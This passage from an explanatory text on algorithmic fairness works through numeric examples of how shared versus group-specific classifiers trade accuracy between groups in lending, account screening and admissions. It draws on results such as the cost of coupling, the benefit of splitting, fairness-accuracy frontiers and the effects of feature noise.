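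| Minority's share | Weight on name, for each 1 on account age | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.79 | 98.7% | 10.4% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 0.89 | 98.1% | 28.0% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 96.6% | 47.9% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 0.30 | 93.7% | 65.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

If the minority makes up a tenth of the accounts, the weights tilt about 28 degrees towards names, compared with 63 degrees for the majority's own rule. The resulting rule is slightly less accurate than a coin toss for the minority, but 91.7% accurate overall. Overall accuracy is highest where the minority's accuracy is lowest, so a company that looked only at overall accuracy would rate highest the rule that works worst for its smallest minority.

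Adding a column for group raises overall accuracy but does little for the minority. When a tenth of the accounts are in the minority, the rule with the fewest errors uses the majority's weights of (2, 1) and sets the minority's cutoff so high or so low that every minority account gets the same answer. Accuracy is then 98.7% for the majority and 50% for the minority, and overall accuracy rises from 91.7% to 93.9%. The website either blocks every account with an ethnic name or lets every fake one through. Separate cutoffs do not improve on the minimax rule either, because that rule gives names zero weight, and both groups then need the same cutoff.

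Replacing the straight line with a curve would not help here. Suppose the two groups are equally large. Common names are as typical of real accounts in the majority as of fake ones in the minority, so when the groups are combined, the name doesn't help predict whether an account of a given age is real. The best shared rule of any shape therefore uses age alone, and its average accuracy over the two groups is 84.1%. The worse-served group's accuracy can't exceed the average, so no rule that ignores group membership can be more than 84.1% accurate for both groups.

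For photographs of birds, separate rules for the two groups can serve only as a benchmark, because nobody knows in advance whether a background is misleading. Anyone who knew both the background and whether it was misleading would already know which kind of bird it was. For people, the group may be on file, so a website or a bank could use separate rules.

### How much balance is enough

If the pooled optimum depends on the mix of cases, someone can change the optimum by collecting more cases from the minority or by counting each of its existing cases several times. In the names example, a training set with equal numbers from each group produces the minimax rule without any change to the training method.

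Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether the mix has to be exactly equal. They used a similar bell-curve model with four subgroups, one for each combination of the two outcomes and the two values of the potentially misleading feature. For each of 49 × 49 × 49 mixes, they found the line with the fewest errors on that mix and calculated its average accuracy over the four subgroups. When both features were equally informative, the balanced mix gave 92.1%. The best tenth of the mixes all gave at least 91.8%, and some of these were far from balanced. Pan and colleagues also derived a formula for which subgroup to collect more data from first, and moving towards balance is often not the quickest way to improve accuracy.

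This is good news for anyone who can't collect a balanced dataset, but average accuracy can hide a loss for one group. In the names example, a training mix of 60% majority and 40% minority gives a line whose average accuracy over the two groups is 83.7%, only 0.4 points below the balanced mix. But the line is 87.7% accurate for the majority and 79.8% accurate for the minority, so the minority's accuracy is more than four points lower than with the balanced mix. Near the balanced mix, the majority gains almost exactly what the minority loses, so the average barely changes. Pan and colleagues use the average mainly because it is easier to handle mathematically, and they also report the accuracy of the worst subgroup in their experiments.

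### The same direction, a different cutoff

Higher values of a feature can predict the same outcome in two groups, but the right cutoff can still differ between them. This happens in the lending example if SAT tutoring simply adds 100 points to a person's score. Tutored applicants average 1,200 and untutored ones 1,100, with a standard deviation of 100 in both groups. For simplicity, suppose that a tutored applicant repays a loan exactly when the score is at least 1,200, and an untutored one exactly when it is at least 1,100. Measured in hundreds of points above 1,200, tutored scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a true cutoff of 0, and untutored scores follow one centred on −1 with a true cutoff of −1.

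Half of each group would repay, and separate cutoffs would get everyone right. A bank with a single cutoff might try 1,150:

| Cutoff | Tutored accuracy | Untutored accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 100% | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| 1,150 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 1,100 | 65.9% | 100% | 82.9% |

With the cutoff at 1,150, the classifier is equally accurate for both groups but makes opposite kinds of mistakes. In the tutored group, it only errs by lending to people who scored between 1,150 and 1,200 and won't repay. In the untutored group, it only errs by refusing people who scored between 1,100 and 1,150 and would have repaid. The false positive rate is 38.3% for tutored applicants and zero for untutored ones. The false negative rates are the reverse, so a creditworthy tutored applicant always gets a loan, while a creditworthy untutored applicant has a 38.3% chance of being refused.

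The table also shows that 1,150 is not the cutoff with the fewest errors, even if the groups are the same size. Raising it to 1,200 corrects the decisions for the 19.1% of tutored applicants who score between 1,150 and 1,200. It adds errors for only 15.0% of untutored applicants, because that range is further from their average. Training would produce a cutoff of either 1,200 or 1,100, which give equally few errors. If one group had a single extra applicant, training would normally produce that group's cutoff, and the other group would get all the errors.

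That result depends on the score predicting outcomes perfectly. Suppose instead that repayment also depends on a random factor the score misses, with a standard deviation of 100 points. Each group would then get only 75.0% accuracy even with its own cutoff. With the compromise of 1,150, both would get 71.3%, so sharing a cutoff lowers accuracy by 3.7 points instead of 19.1. The drop is smaller because people just above or below a group's own cutoff are now nearly as likely to repay as not, so putting them on the wrong side lowers accuracy only slightly. For groups of equal size, the compromise is now also the shared cutoff with the fewest errors.

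Adding a column for group to the classifier's inputs cancels a fixed shift like this one, so if outcomes are perfectly predictable, the classifier is 100% accurate for both groups. The column cannot cancel a reversed sign, because that changes the scores by different amounts for different people.

### When a squared feature removes the conflict

Wang and colleagues have an example in which the two groups need opposite rules but mostly have different feature values. Imagine two towns, with x as people's weight for their height. In the thin town, x follows a bell curve centred on −μ with a standard deviation of 1, and the healthy people are those above −μ. In the heavy town, the curve is centred on μ, and the healthy people are those below μ. (The towns are an illustration, and the example itself is purely mathematical.)

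A rule with one cutoff must classify people as healthy either above the cutoff or below it. If it classifies people above the cutoff as healthy, it has the wrong direction for the heavy town and can be right there only about people between the cutoff and μ. Half of the town lies on each side of μ, so the rule is wrong about at least half of the town. If it classifies people below the cutoff as healthy, it is wrong about at least half of the thin town. The problem is again the reversed sign, and the conclusion holds however far apart the towns are.

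A doctor would use a normal range instead. The rule "healthy if x is between −μ and μ" has the right lower limit for the thin town and the right upper limit for the heavy one. It misclassifies only people in the thin town who are above μ and people in the heavy town who are below −μ. With μ = 1, each town's wrong limit is two standard deviations from its average, so the rule misclassifies about 2.3% of each town. With μ = 2, it misclassifies about 3 in 100,000.

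A rule that accepts a range of x is linear in x and x², though not in x alone. With μ = 1, the rule classifies a person as healthy if −x² ≥ −1, which puts a weight of 0 on x and −1 on x². On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and x² on the vertical axis, everybody lies on a U-shaped curve, and the horizontal line at height 1 separates the people inside the range from those outside it. For any range from a to b, the weights are a + b on x and −1 on x², and the cutoff is ab.

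The same training method, with the same data on the same people, can be no better than a coin toss for one town or about 98% accurate for both, depending on whether the data include the square of one column. The rule is still group-blind, since it contains no column for the town. It works because x is strongly related to where a person lives. If the towns are the same size and μ = 1, someone with x = −1 is about seven times as likely to come from the thin town as from the heavy one. The lower end of the range therefore matters mostly for the thin town, and the upper end mostly for the heavy one.

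Wang and colleagues conjecture more generally that when two groups differ in both their feature distributions and their labelling functions, the advantage of separate rules depends on how flexible the allowed rules are. A flexible enough shared rule can copy each group's own rule in the region where that group's members are found. A plain linear rule is among the least flexible, so a developer who finds a large accuracy gap should try adding squares and products of the existing features before concluding that only separate rules will work. A shared rule with these added features may also be easier to justify where using group membership is illegal.

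The remedy gets weaker as the groups' features become more alike. If μ is 0.5, so that the towns' averages are one standard deviation apart instead of two, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 misclassifies about 15.9% of each town. At μ = 0, the range is empty and x has the same distribution in both towns, but the healthy people are those above zero in one town and those below zero in the other. No function of x can tell the towns apart, and the accuracies of any shared rule in the two towns add up to 100%.

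## Proofs about when sharing a rule must cost accuracy

A general result needs a measure of how much accuracy is lost when any two groups share a rule, not just two groups that are mirror images of each other. Dwork et al. and Wang et al. each define such a measure and prove how large it can be.

### The cost of coupling

Dwork and colleagues start with a family of rules, such as all linear classifiers. They compare one rule for everyone that has group membership as an input (for linear classifiers, shared weights with group cutoffs) with a separate rule for each group. The cost of coupling is the largest difference this can make to the overall loss in any possible population:

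cost of coupling = max over populations of (lowest loss with one rule − lowest loss with separate rules).

Dwork and colleagues prove that with two groups and yes-or-no answers, the cost of coupling for linear classifiers, measured in error rate, is at least 1/4.

Four equally common kinds of people are enough to reach that figure. Each person has a feature x₁ equal to 0 or 1 and belongs to group 0 or group 1. In group 0 the right answer is yes when x₁ = 1, and in group 1 it is yes when x₁ = 0. Separate rules for the two groups make no errors. A single linear classifier gives x₁ the same weight in both groups, so the weight has the wrong sign for one of them. No choice of cutoff can classify more than half of that group correctly, so even the best single classifier misclassifies a quarter of the population.

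With two groups, sharing a linear classifier can't lower overall accuracy by more than 25 percentage points either. The classifier can always use the larger group's best weights and set the smaller group's cutoff so that every member gets that group's more common answer. It is then wrong about at most half of the smaller group, which is at most half of the population.

The same bound holds for linear regression, which predicts a number and whose loss is the squared difference between that number and the true value. For the four kinds of people above, the best single formula predicts 1/2 for everyone. Each prediction is off by 1/2, so the loss is 1/4.

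The result also holds for decision trees of limited size. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each path. A tree of unlimited size can split by group first and then treat the two groups separately, so the groups can share it without losing accuracy. If the number of paths is capped, a tree that does this has on average only half as many paths for each group. Dwork and colleagues add that the argument extends easily to logistic regression and, with more work, to neural networks of limited size.

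They also show that if the cost of coupling is a positive number c, there is a population in which every shared rule gives some group a loss at least c higher than it would have under another rule from the same family. The overall loss is an average of the groups' losses, weighted by their size, so if separate rules lower it by c, they must lower at least one group's loss by c or more. This holds for every shared rule in the family, so reweighting the data or adding a fairness requirement to the training cannot remove this gap.

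### The benefit of splitting

Wang and colleagues judge a rule by the group it serves worse:

benefit of splitting = worse group's loss under the best shared rule − worse group's loss under separate rules.

The shared rule is group-blind, and the best one is the minimax rule. Wang and colleagues calculate the benefit of separate rules for a particular pair of groups, not for the worst possible pair, and at first they allow rules of any shape. A rule outputs a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the average distance between that number and the labelling function, which gives the true chance of a positive outcome. A separate rule that outputs its group's labelling function therefore has zero loss, even if individual outcomes are uncertain.

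The benefit depends on how much the labelling functions disagree and how much the feature distributions overlap. If the labelling functions are the same, one rule can give everyone the correct probability, so the benefit is zero. This is true of the lender's groups A and B, which have different base rates but the same labelling function.

If the two groups have the same feature distribution, the benefit is exactly half the average disagreement, ½ E|y₁(x) − y₀(x)|. At each x, the shared output's distances from y₀(x) and y₁(x) add up to at least |y₁(x) − y₀(x)|. Averaged over x, the two groups' losses add up to at least the average disagreement, so the larger loss is at least half of it. A rule that always outputs the midpoint of y₀(x) and y₁(x) gives each group a loss of exactly half the average disagreement.

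For example, groups A and C differ only in the share of late payers who repay (45% and 90%). The best shared rule gives late payers a 67.5% chance of repaying. This is 22.5 points off for the fifth of each group who have paid late, so the average loss is 4.5 points. That loss is in the estimated chances, and the effect on decisions is smaller. If the lender approves late payers from both groups instead of refusing those from A, A's error rate rises only from 13% to 15%, and C's does not change.

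The benefit is also zero if the two groups have no feature values in common, no matter how much the labelling functions disagree, because the features then reveal which group a person belongs to.

Most pairs of groups overlap partly. Suppose x₁ predicts opposite outcomes in two groups, and the lender also knows which of two towns each applicant lives in. Most of one group lives in the north, and most of the other lives in the south. The best shared rule follows the first group's pattern in the north and the second group's in the south, so it is wrong about anyone who lives in the other group's town:

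| Share of each group in its own town | Accuracy of the best shared rule, both groups | Benefit of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 points |
| 70% | 70% | 30 points |
| 90% | 90% | 10 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Wang and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on this loss for any pair of groups. The bounds are equal in the three extreme cases but can be loose in between. For the 90% row, the upper bound is about 45 points, while the true loss is 10.

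Two groups may also need lines that differ by much less than a full reversal. Suppose two features are spread evenly in all directions around a centre, with the same distribution in both groups, and each group's true boundary is a straight line through the centre. If one line has to turn through δ degrees to match the other, the two lines disagree about δ/180 of the people. The best shared line lies halfway between them and is wrong about δ/360 of each group. Each group therefore loses 2.8 percentage points of accuracy when the angle is 10 degrees, 8.3 when it is 30, and 25 when it is 90. At 180 degrees the groups are mirror images, and each loses 50 points. A curve would do no better than the halfway line, since the features have the same distribution in both groups.

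All these figures give the two groups equal weight. If errors are counted over the whole population, the benefit of separate rules is at most the minority's share multiplied by the average disagreement among its members. When the minority is 5% of the population, separate rules can lower the overall loss by at most 5 percentage points, even if the shared rule is wrong about all of its members.

### Separated groups and a straight line

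The last row of the table with the two towns is for rules of any shape. A linear classifier that uses x₁ and the town does much worse. If each group lives entirely in its own town, the town works like a column for group, so the worse-served group gets at most 50% accuracy. In this population, the benefit of splitting is 50 points for linear classifiers and zero for rules of any shape. A linear classifier also falls short for the thin town and the heavy town, where a range worked and a single cutoff did not.

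Wang and colleagues prove bounds on the benefit of giving each group its own rule when the rules must come from a restricted family. The benefit is at most the share of people about whom the two groups' best rules in the family disagree, measured in the group where that share is smaller. It is at least half the share in the other group, minus two penalties. The first is the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The second is one and a half times the sum of the two best rules' losses, each measured on its own group.

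The upper bound no longer contains a term for overlap, so it no longer guarantees that separated groups lose little accuracy by sharing one rule. The lower bound is also uninformative for these groups. In the example of the two towns, it is 50 − 100 = −50 points, while the true benefit is 50. For separated groups, the benefit has to be worked out for each family of rules.

Wang and colleagues also prove that there is a population in which every group-blind linear classifier has a loss of at least 1/2 for some group, and they prove the same for decision trees. This is twice the figure that Dwork and colleagues found, mainly because Wang and colleagues measure loss in the worse-served group rather than overall. In the population with four kinds of people, a linear classifier that sees the group can be right about everyone in one group and half of the other, so its error rate is 25% overall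 and 50% in the worse-served group. The shared rule can also use group membership in the cost of coupling but not in the benefit of splitting.

### Every pair of errors a shared rule can reach

A single number for the lost accuracy doesn't show the choice between rules that favour one group and rules that favour the other. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe the whole range of choices by plotting each rule on a graph, with one group's error on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The rules can be limited to linear ones. The decision maker may also choose at random between two rules, and so achieve any point on the line segment between them.

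A point is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other attainable point is at least as good on the first group's error, the second group's error and the gap between them, and better on at least one. People who agree that lower errors and smaller gaps are better, but disagree about how much each matters, will all choose points on the frontier. The pooled optimum and the minimax rule are both on it.

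The website that judges accounts by name and age gives these points:

| Rule | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the majority | 1.3% | 91.0% |
| Pooled optimum, minority a tenth of accounts | 3.4% | 52.1% |
| Pooled optimum, minority a fifth of accounts | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Minimax rule | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Best for the minority | 91.0% | 1.3% |

The frontier runs from the first row to the last. At the pooled optimum for a minority of a tenth, a small increase in the majority's error reduces the minority's error by nine times as much, because the majority is nine times as large. As the rule moves towards equal errors, each further reduction in the minority's error requires a larger increase in the majority's. With separate rules, the website could achieve each group's best error, 1.3% for both, which no shared linear rule comes close to.

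Liang and colleagues call the features group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule, as in the website example. The frontier then runs between the two groups' best points, and moving along it to lower one group's error raises the other's. A rule that raises both errors to narrow the gap is never on this frontier, however much the decision maker cares about equality. Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who controls which inputs an algorithm may use, while someone else picks the most accurate algorithm. They prove that with group-balanced features, banning the use of group membership makes the outcome worse by the standards of every regulator who values accuracy and small gaps.

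The features are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error at both ends. An earlier draft by Liang, Lu and Mu (2022), also titled *Algorithm Design*, includes a small example. Half of each group has the positive outcome, and a yes-or-no score is right about three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other. Following the score is the best rule for both groups, with errors of 25% and 33%, so sharing a rule doesn't reduce accuracy for either group. But the only way to make the errors equal is to ignore the score, which raises both to 50%. The frontier in this example includes every step from following the score to ignoring it, because each step narrows the gap between the two errors.

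### Estimating a shared rule from a sample

The frontier applies to a decision maker who knows everything about both groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies one who has only a sample. The decision maker predicts a number with a linear formula, and the loss is the squared error. Each group has its own true weights, and the outcomes are equally noisy in both. The decision maker wants the shared formula that minimises λ times the first group's error plus (1 − λ) times the second's.

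With one feature, the ideal shared weight is an average of the two groups' true weights. Each true weight counts in proportion to the importance the decision maker gives that group, multiplied by the feature's variance in that group. Suppose the true weights are 3 and 1 and the groups matter equally. If the feature varies equally in both groups, the ideal shared weight is 2. If the feature's standard deviation is twice as large in the first group, its variance is four times as large, and the ideal shared weight is (4 × 3 + 1)/5 = 2.6.

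Estimates from a sample can therefore be wrong in two ways. Noisy outcomes lead to errors in each group's estimated weight. If the decision maker doesn't know how the features vary, they must estimate that too, and errors in this estimate distort the average of the weights. The second problem grows with the difference between the groups' weights and disappears if the weights are the same, since the average of 3 and 3 is 3 whatever the variances.

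This affects how to divide a sampling budget. If the decision maker already knows how the features vary, Fallah and colleagues recommend

n₁/n₂ = λρ₁ / ((1 − λ)ρ₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the standard deviations of the features. For the groups above, a budget of 1,200 people should be split into 800 from the first group and 400 from the second. In their formula, an even split would raise the cost of estimation by about 11%. A lender may be in this position, because it knows the characteristics of everyone who applied but only sees repayment from people who got a loan. If the decision maker doesn't know how the features vary, and the groups' weights are far apart, the second problem dominates and the sample should be divided nearly evenly.

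A small sample from one group raises the expected error for both groups, because both get the same formula. When the decision maker knows how the features vary, each group's expected extra error is proportional to its variance, so in this example the first group's is four times the second's. In a particular sample, one group may do better than it would under the ideal formula, but the other group then loses enough to make the weighted total worse. With large samples, a given group does better almost half the time. A lender could therefore choose its preferred balance between two groups and end up with a different one by chance. Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in logistic regression.

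### One predictor for many groups

If the rule doesn't have to be linear and can use group membership, a single predictor can do nearly as well for every group as that group's best linear rule. This is the subject of multi-group learning, which allows many groups that may overlap, such as women, people over 60 and residents of one city. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, explain that the predictor has to match the best of a list of candidate rules within each group. Because different groups may have different best rules, the predictor is usually not on the list.

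One way to build such a predictor is to go through past cases one at a time, keeping a score for every pair of a candidate rule and a group. A pair counts only when the person in the case belongs to its group, and pairs whose rules predict well gain influence. For a new person, the predictor picks a rule at random from the pairs for that person's groups, favoring the more influential pairs. A simpler method would train a separate rule for every combination of group memberships, but many overlapping groups can produce too many combinations, with too few cases in each.

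The guarantee depends on how many past cases come from the group. The predictor's error is above that of the group's best candidate rule by at most roughly

√(log(number of rules × number of groups) / number of cases from the group).

With 1,000 candidate rules, 50 groups and 400 cases from the group in question, this is 16 points, and the full formula multiplies it by a constant of at least 3. That guarantee is too weak to be useful, though the predictor may do much better in practice. With 40,000 cases, it is 1.6 points before the constant. Sun and colleagues prove that the same predictor improves much faster with more data if the group's best candidate rule is also the best rule of any kind for that group, and outcomes are never close to 50-50.

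The guarantees are strongest when every group has a candidate rule that is always right, as mirror-image groups do. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) proves the tightest known limits on error for this case. If the candidates are straight lines on a graph of two features, and about 400 of the past cases come from a group chosen in advance, the expected error in that group is at most 3/400, or 0.75%. A guarantee for all groups at once must in general be slightly weaker. These limits are consistent with the result that a linear classifier can be stuck at 50%, because the predictor in these proofs can follow a different line for each group.

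### From a proof to a real pair of groups

The cost of coupling is a maximum over all possible populations, so a single example, even an invented one, is enough to prove that it is at least 1/4. The proof doesn't show how many real pairs of groups resemble the pair in that example. The benefit of splitting is defined for a particular pair of groups, but calculating it requires both groups' labelling functions and feature distributions, which have to be estimated from data.

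Wang and colleagues propose a way to estimate the benefit of using separate rules. They train one classifier to predict the group from the features and another in each group to predict the outcome, then combine the three in a small optimisation problem. Here they measure the loss by the larger of a group's false positive and false negative rates. They tested the method on simulated groups of 10,000 people each, varying the groups' true dividing lines from identical to opposite. Its estimates were closer to the true benefit than those from training shared and separate rules and comparing them.

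They also prove bounds for rules learned from a sample. The benefit of separate rules can then be negative, because a small group's rule may fit chance patterns in its few cases. These bounds include a wide margin for sampling error. For straight-line rules with two features, at 95% confidence, the margin is about 100 points when the smaller group has 1,000 people and shrinks to 5 points only at around 650,000. The bounds explain what makes separate rules worthwhile, but for most real datasets they are too wide to settle whether a particular lender or hospital should use separate rules.

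The shape of the frontier is also hard to predict. Liang and colleagues write that it may take a comprehensive data analysis to learn whether group-balanced or group-skewed features are more typical. Of the two healthcare datasets they examined, one was group-skewed and the other group-balanced.

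## Unequal accuracy when both groups follow the same pattern

Most of the large accuracy gaps described so far appeared because the two groups needed different rules. But a classifier can also be less accurate for one group when the features predict the outcome in the same way for both. Separate rules may not help in that case, so a developer needs to know what causes a gap before trying to close it.

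### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available features. Bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice here, is the error that a type of model adds because it can't reproduce the best prediction, however many cases it learns from. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of past cases instead of another. Since each group's error is a sum, the gap between groups A and B is a sum of three differences:

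gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|.

Repayment is harder to predict in the lender's group B than in group A. The most accurate rule for either group approves applicants with a clean record, 5% of whom default, and refuses late payers, 45% of whom would have repaid. Only a fifth of A have paid late, compared with half of B, so the error rate is 13% in A and 25% in B. Separate rules for the two groups would be identical, so they wouldn't reduce either error rate.

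The remedy is a new variable that helps distinguish late payers who will repay from those who won't. Suppose the lender finds out who has a steady job. In both groups, half of the late payers do. Of these, 80% repay, compared with 10% of late payers without steady jobs. If, among late payers, the lender approves only those with steady jobs, the error for late payers falls from 45% to 15%. A's error falls to 7% and B's to 10%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 3.

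As an example of bias, suppose a blood test reading is normal between 20 and 30 for everyone. The readings of 900 people are spread evenly from 15 to 25, and those of another 100 people from 20 to 40. The single cutoff with the fewest errors is "normal if at least 20", which is right about everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one. Adding the square of the reading as a feature helps, as it did for the thin town and the heavy one, and makes the rule right about everyone. Keeping the cutoff of 20 for the larger group and using "normal if at most 30" for the smaller one would also be right about everyone. So separate linear rules can help even when both groups follow the same pattern, if that pattern is not a straight line. Chen and colleagues note that linear models often fit a curved pattern well only in a small region, and two groups may lie in different regions.

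Variance depends on how many cases the lender has to learn from. Suppose 70% of self-employed applicants repay, whichever group they belong to, but the lender has records of only five. It predicts that future self-employed applicants will do what most of those five did. There is a 16% chance that at least three defaulted, in which case the lender wrongly concludes that it should refuse the self-employed. Averaged over possible samples, this adds 6.5 percentage points to the error rate for self-employed applicants. If they make up 40% of one group and 2% of the other, it adds 2.6 points to the first group's error rate and 0.1 to the second's. With records of 50 self-employed borrowers, the chance of the wrong conclusion is below 1%.

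The three parts add up exactly for squared error. For yes-or-no decisions, Chen and colleagues have to weight them, because an answer that differs from the best one is sometimes correct. Suppose 90% of people with a certain record repay, and 20% of all possible training samples would lead the lender to refuse them. The noise is 10% and the variance is 20%, but the error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%, rather than their sum, 30%. Their formula gives 26% by multiplying the noise by 0.6, the share of samples that lead to the best answer minus the share that don't.

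### Finding the cause

An analyst can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples of the data. Noise is much harder to estimate. Without assumptions about the data, no method is guaranteed to get close to the true noise level, however many cases there are.

Chen and colleagues therefore look at how each group's error falls as the number of cases n grows. The error usually follows a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A developer trains the model on subsets of different sizes, fits a curve for each group and extends it to larger n. If the errors are 10% + 1/√n in one group and 10% + 2/√n in the other, the gap is 5 points with 400 cases from each group and 1 point with 10,000. If the second group's δ is 18% instead, the gap will never fall below 8 points, and the developer should look for new variables or a different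 model instead of more cases. The method is only a rough guide, because δ is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

Since δ includes both noise and bias, the curves don't show how much of the gap comes from each. One way to find out is to try a more flexible model and see whether the gap shrinks. When the cause seems to be noise, Chen and colleagues suggest searching for types of people, such as patients with a particular disease, among whom the gap is unusually wide. A new variable is most likely to help with predictions for these people.

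They also prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it has more information, or more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. The proof takes one line. A gap of zero means that

N_B − N_A = (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B).

If the left side isn't zero, the right side can't be either, so the model must have some bias or variance, unlike the best possible classifier, which has neither.

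In the lending example, a lender who knows only the payment record can't get B's error below 25%. The lender can close the gap only by raising A's error from 13% to 25%, for instance by reversing a random 16% of the decisions about A. Chen and colleagues consider such random reversals unjustifiable in medicine. They accept trading accuracy for equality only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more. They propose collecting new variables, which can be expensive. But the lender who asked about jobs made fewer errors about both groups, which no adjustment to the old rule could have done.

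### Equal measurement noise can have unequal effects

Even when two groups follow the same pattern, a classifier can be less accurate for one because the data about that group are worse. In lending, for example, Fallah and colleagues cite research showing that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. But *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that a gap can appear even with unlimited data, the same true pattern and equally noisy measurements of everybody.

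Suppose a college wants to predict how students will perform. Performance y equals knowledge z in both groups, but the college sees only a test score, x = z + u, where u is luck on the day. Luck averages zero and has a variance of 1 for every student. In one group, knowledge averages 1 with a variance of 0.5, and in the other it averages 4 with a variance of 1. The group with less knowledge is twice as large. (A sentence in the paper gives the sizes the other way round, but its results require these.)

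The average knowledge of all students is (2 × 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Its variance is the average variance within the groups, 2/3, plus the variance of the two group averages, 2, which makes 8/3. The best straight line for predicting y from x has the slope

variance of knowledge / (variance of knowledge + variance of luck) = (8/3) / (8/3 + 1) = 8/11.

The line passes through the overall average, where x and y are both 2, so its intercept is 2 − 16/11 = 6/11.

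The slope is below 1 because a high score is partly good luck. The line therefore pulls every prediction towards the overall average of 2. Students in the larger group, who average 1, get an average prediction of 14/11, or 1.27, which is 0.27 too high. Students in the smaller group, who average 4, get 38/11, or 3.45, which is 0.55 too low. Khani and Liang show that with one feature, the difference between the two average errors is always the amount by which the slope falls below 1, times the difference between the group averages. Here that is 3/11 × 3, or about 0.82.

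The same shrinkage affects squared error, which is 0.64 in the larger group and 0.90 in the smaller one. The smaller group's error is higher both because its members are further from the overall average and because their knowledge varies more. Measurement noise would worsen predictions equally for two groups with the same average and variance, but more noise widens the gap between groups that differ. In the extreme case, the score carries no information and might as well be left out. The best prediction is then 2 for everyone, which on average is 1 too high for the larger group and 2 too low for the smaller.

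Both groups follow the same pattern in knowledge, but not in test scores. For a student with a score of 3, the expected knowledge is 1 + (3 − 1)/3 = 1.67 in the larger group and 4 + (3 − 4)/2 = 3.5 in the smaller one. Suppose the college admits students whose predicted performance is at least 3. With the shared line, a student needs a score of 3.375, so the college refuses both of these students, although the second would probably do well enough. Two groups that share a pattern may therefore not share it in the measured features. Real admission tests raise the same problem.

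### Adding the group

The college could add a column for group, so that both groups share the same weights but each group has its own cutoff. The best slope now depends only on the variance within groups, so it is (2/3)/(2/3 + 1) = 2/5. The predictions are 0.6 + 0.4x for the larger group and 2.4 + 0.4x for the smaller.

| | Shared line | Line with a column for group |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, larger group | 0.27 too high | 0 |
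| Average error, smaller group | 0.55 too low | 0 |
| Squared error, larger group | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Squared error, smaller group | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Average prediction for a student with knowledge 3, larger group | 2.73 | 1.8 |
| Average prediction for a student with knowledge 3, smaller group | 2.73 | 3.6 |

The column brings the average error in each group to zero and makes predictions more accurate for both. But two students with the same knowledge now get predictions 1.8 apart because they belong to different groups. The larger group's most knowledgeable students lose most, because the line pulls their predictions towards their group's lower average. The noisier the test, the more weight the line puts on group membership.

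Khani and Liang call this difference the counterfactual loss discrepancy, and they acknowledge two objections to it. Nobody can observe a student's true knowledge, so it is hard to tell which students know the same amount. Some scholars also doubt that it makes sense to ask what would happen to a person if their race or sex were different.

Using group membership also makes old differences last longer. Suppose the two groups come to have the same average knowledge, and the college keeps adding new records to its old ones. If the groups are equally large and equally varied, the shared line's average errors become equal for both groups at once. The line with a column for group still favours the group that used to score higher. With one batch of old records and nine equally large batches of new ones, about a tenth of the original difference remains.

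Collecting data on more students doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same students repeatedly, so that the developer can estimate the noise and correct for it. If the college averaged two tests for each student, the variance of luck would halve, and the difference between the groups' average errors under the shared line would fall from 0.82 to 0.47. With four tests, it would fall to 0.26.

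The college could also use the raw score as its prediction. The average error would then be zero in both groups, and students with the same knowledge would get the same prediction on average. The squared error would be 1 in both groups, which closes the gap but is higher than either group's squared error with the shared line.

### When a small group gains from a larger one

A shared rule is trained on many more cases than a rule fitted only to a small group, but most of those cases come from outside that group. Which rule works better for the small group depends on how similar the groups are and how much data there is.

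Suppose a lender predicts a number by multiplying one feature by a weight. In both groups, the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and outcomes vary randomly around the same true pattern, also with a variance of 1. Estimating the weight from n cases adds about 1/n to the average squared prediction error. If the lender estimates a separate weight for each group, using 100 cases from one and 900 from the other, the added error is about 0.01 for the smaller group and 0.0011 for the larger one.

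If the lender pools the cases, the estimate is much more stable, but it is now an average that is nine-tenths the large group's weight. The added error, in thousandths, depends on how far apart the true weights are:

| Difference between true weights | Small group, separate | Small group, pooled | Large group, separate | Large group, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
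| 0.2 | 10 | 33.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Pooling reduces the error for both groups as long as the squared difference between the true weights is less than 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which here means a difference below about 0.105. Whether pooling helps or hurts, it changes the small group's error far more than the large group's. With ten times as many cases from each group, the limit falls to 0.033, so separate rules become better for groups whose weights differ by 0.05. In this example, the lender should pool when the difference between the groups is too small to detect reliably from the data.

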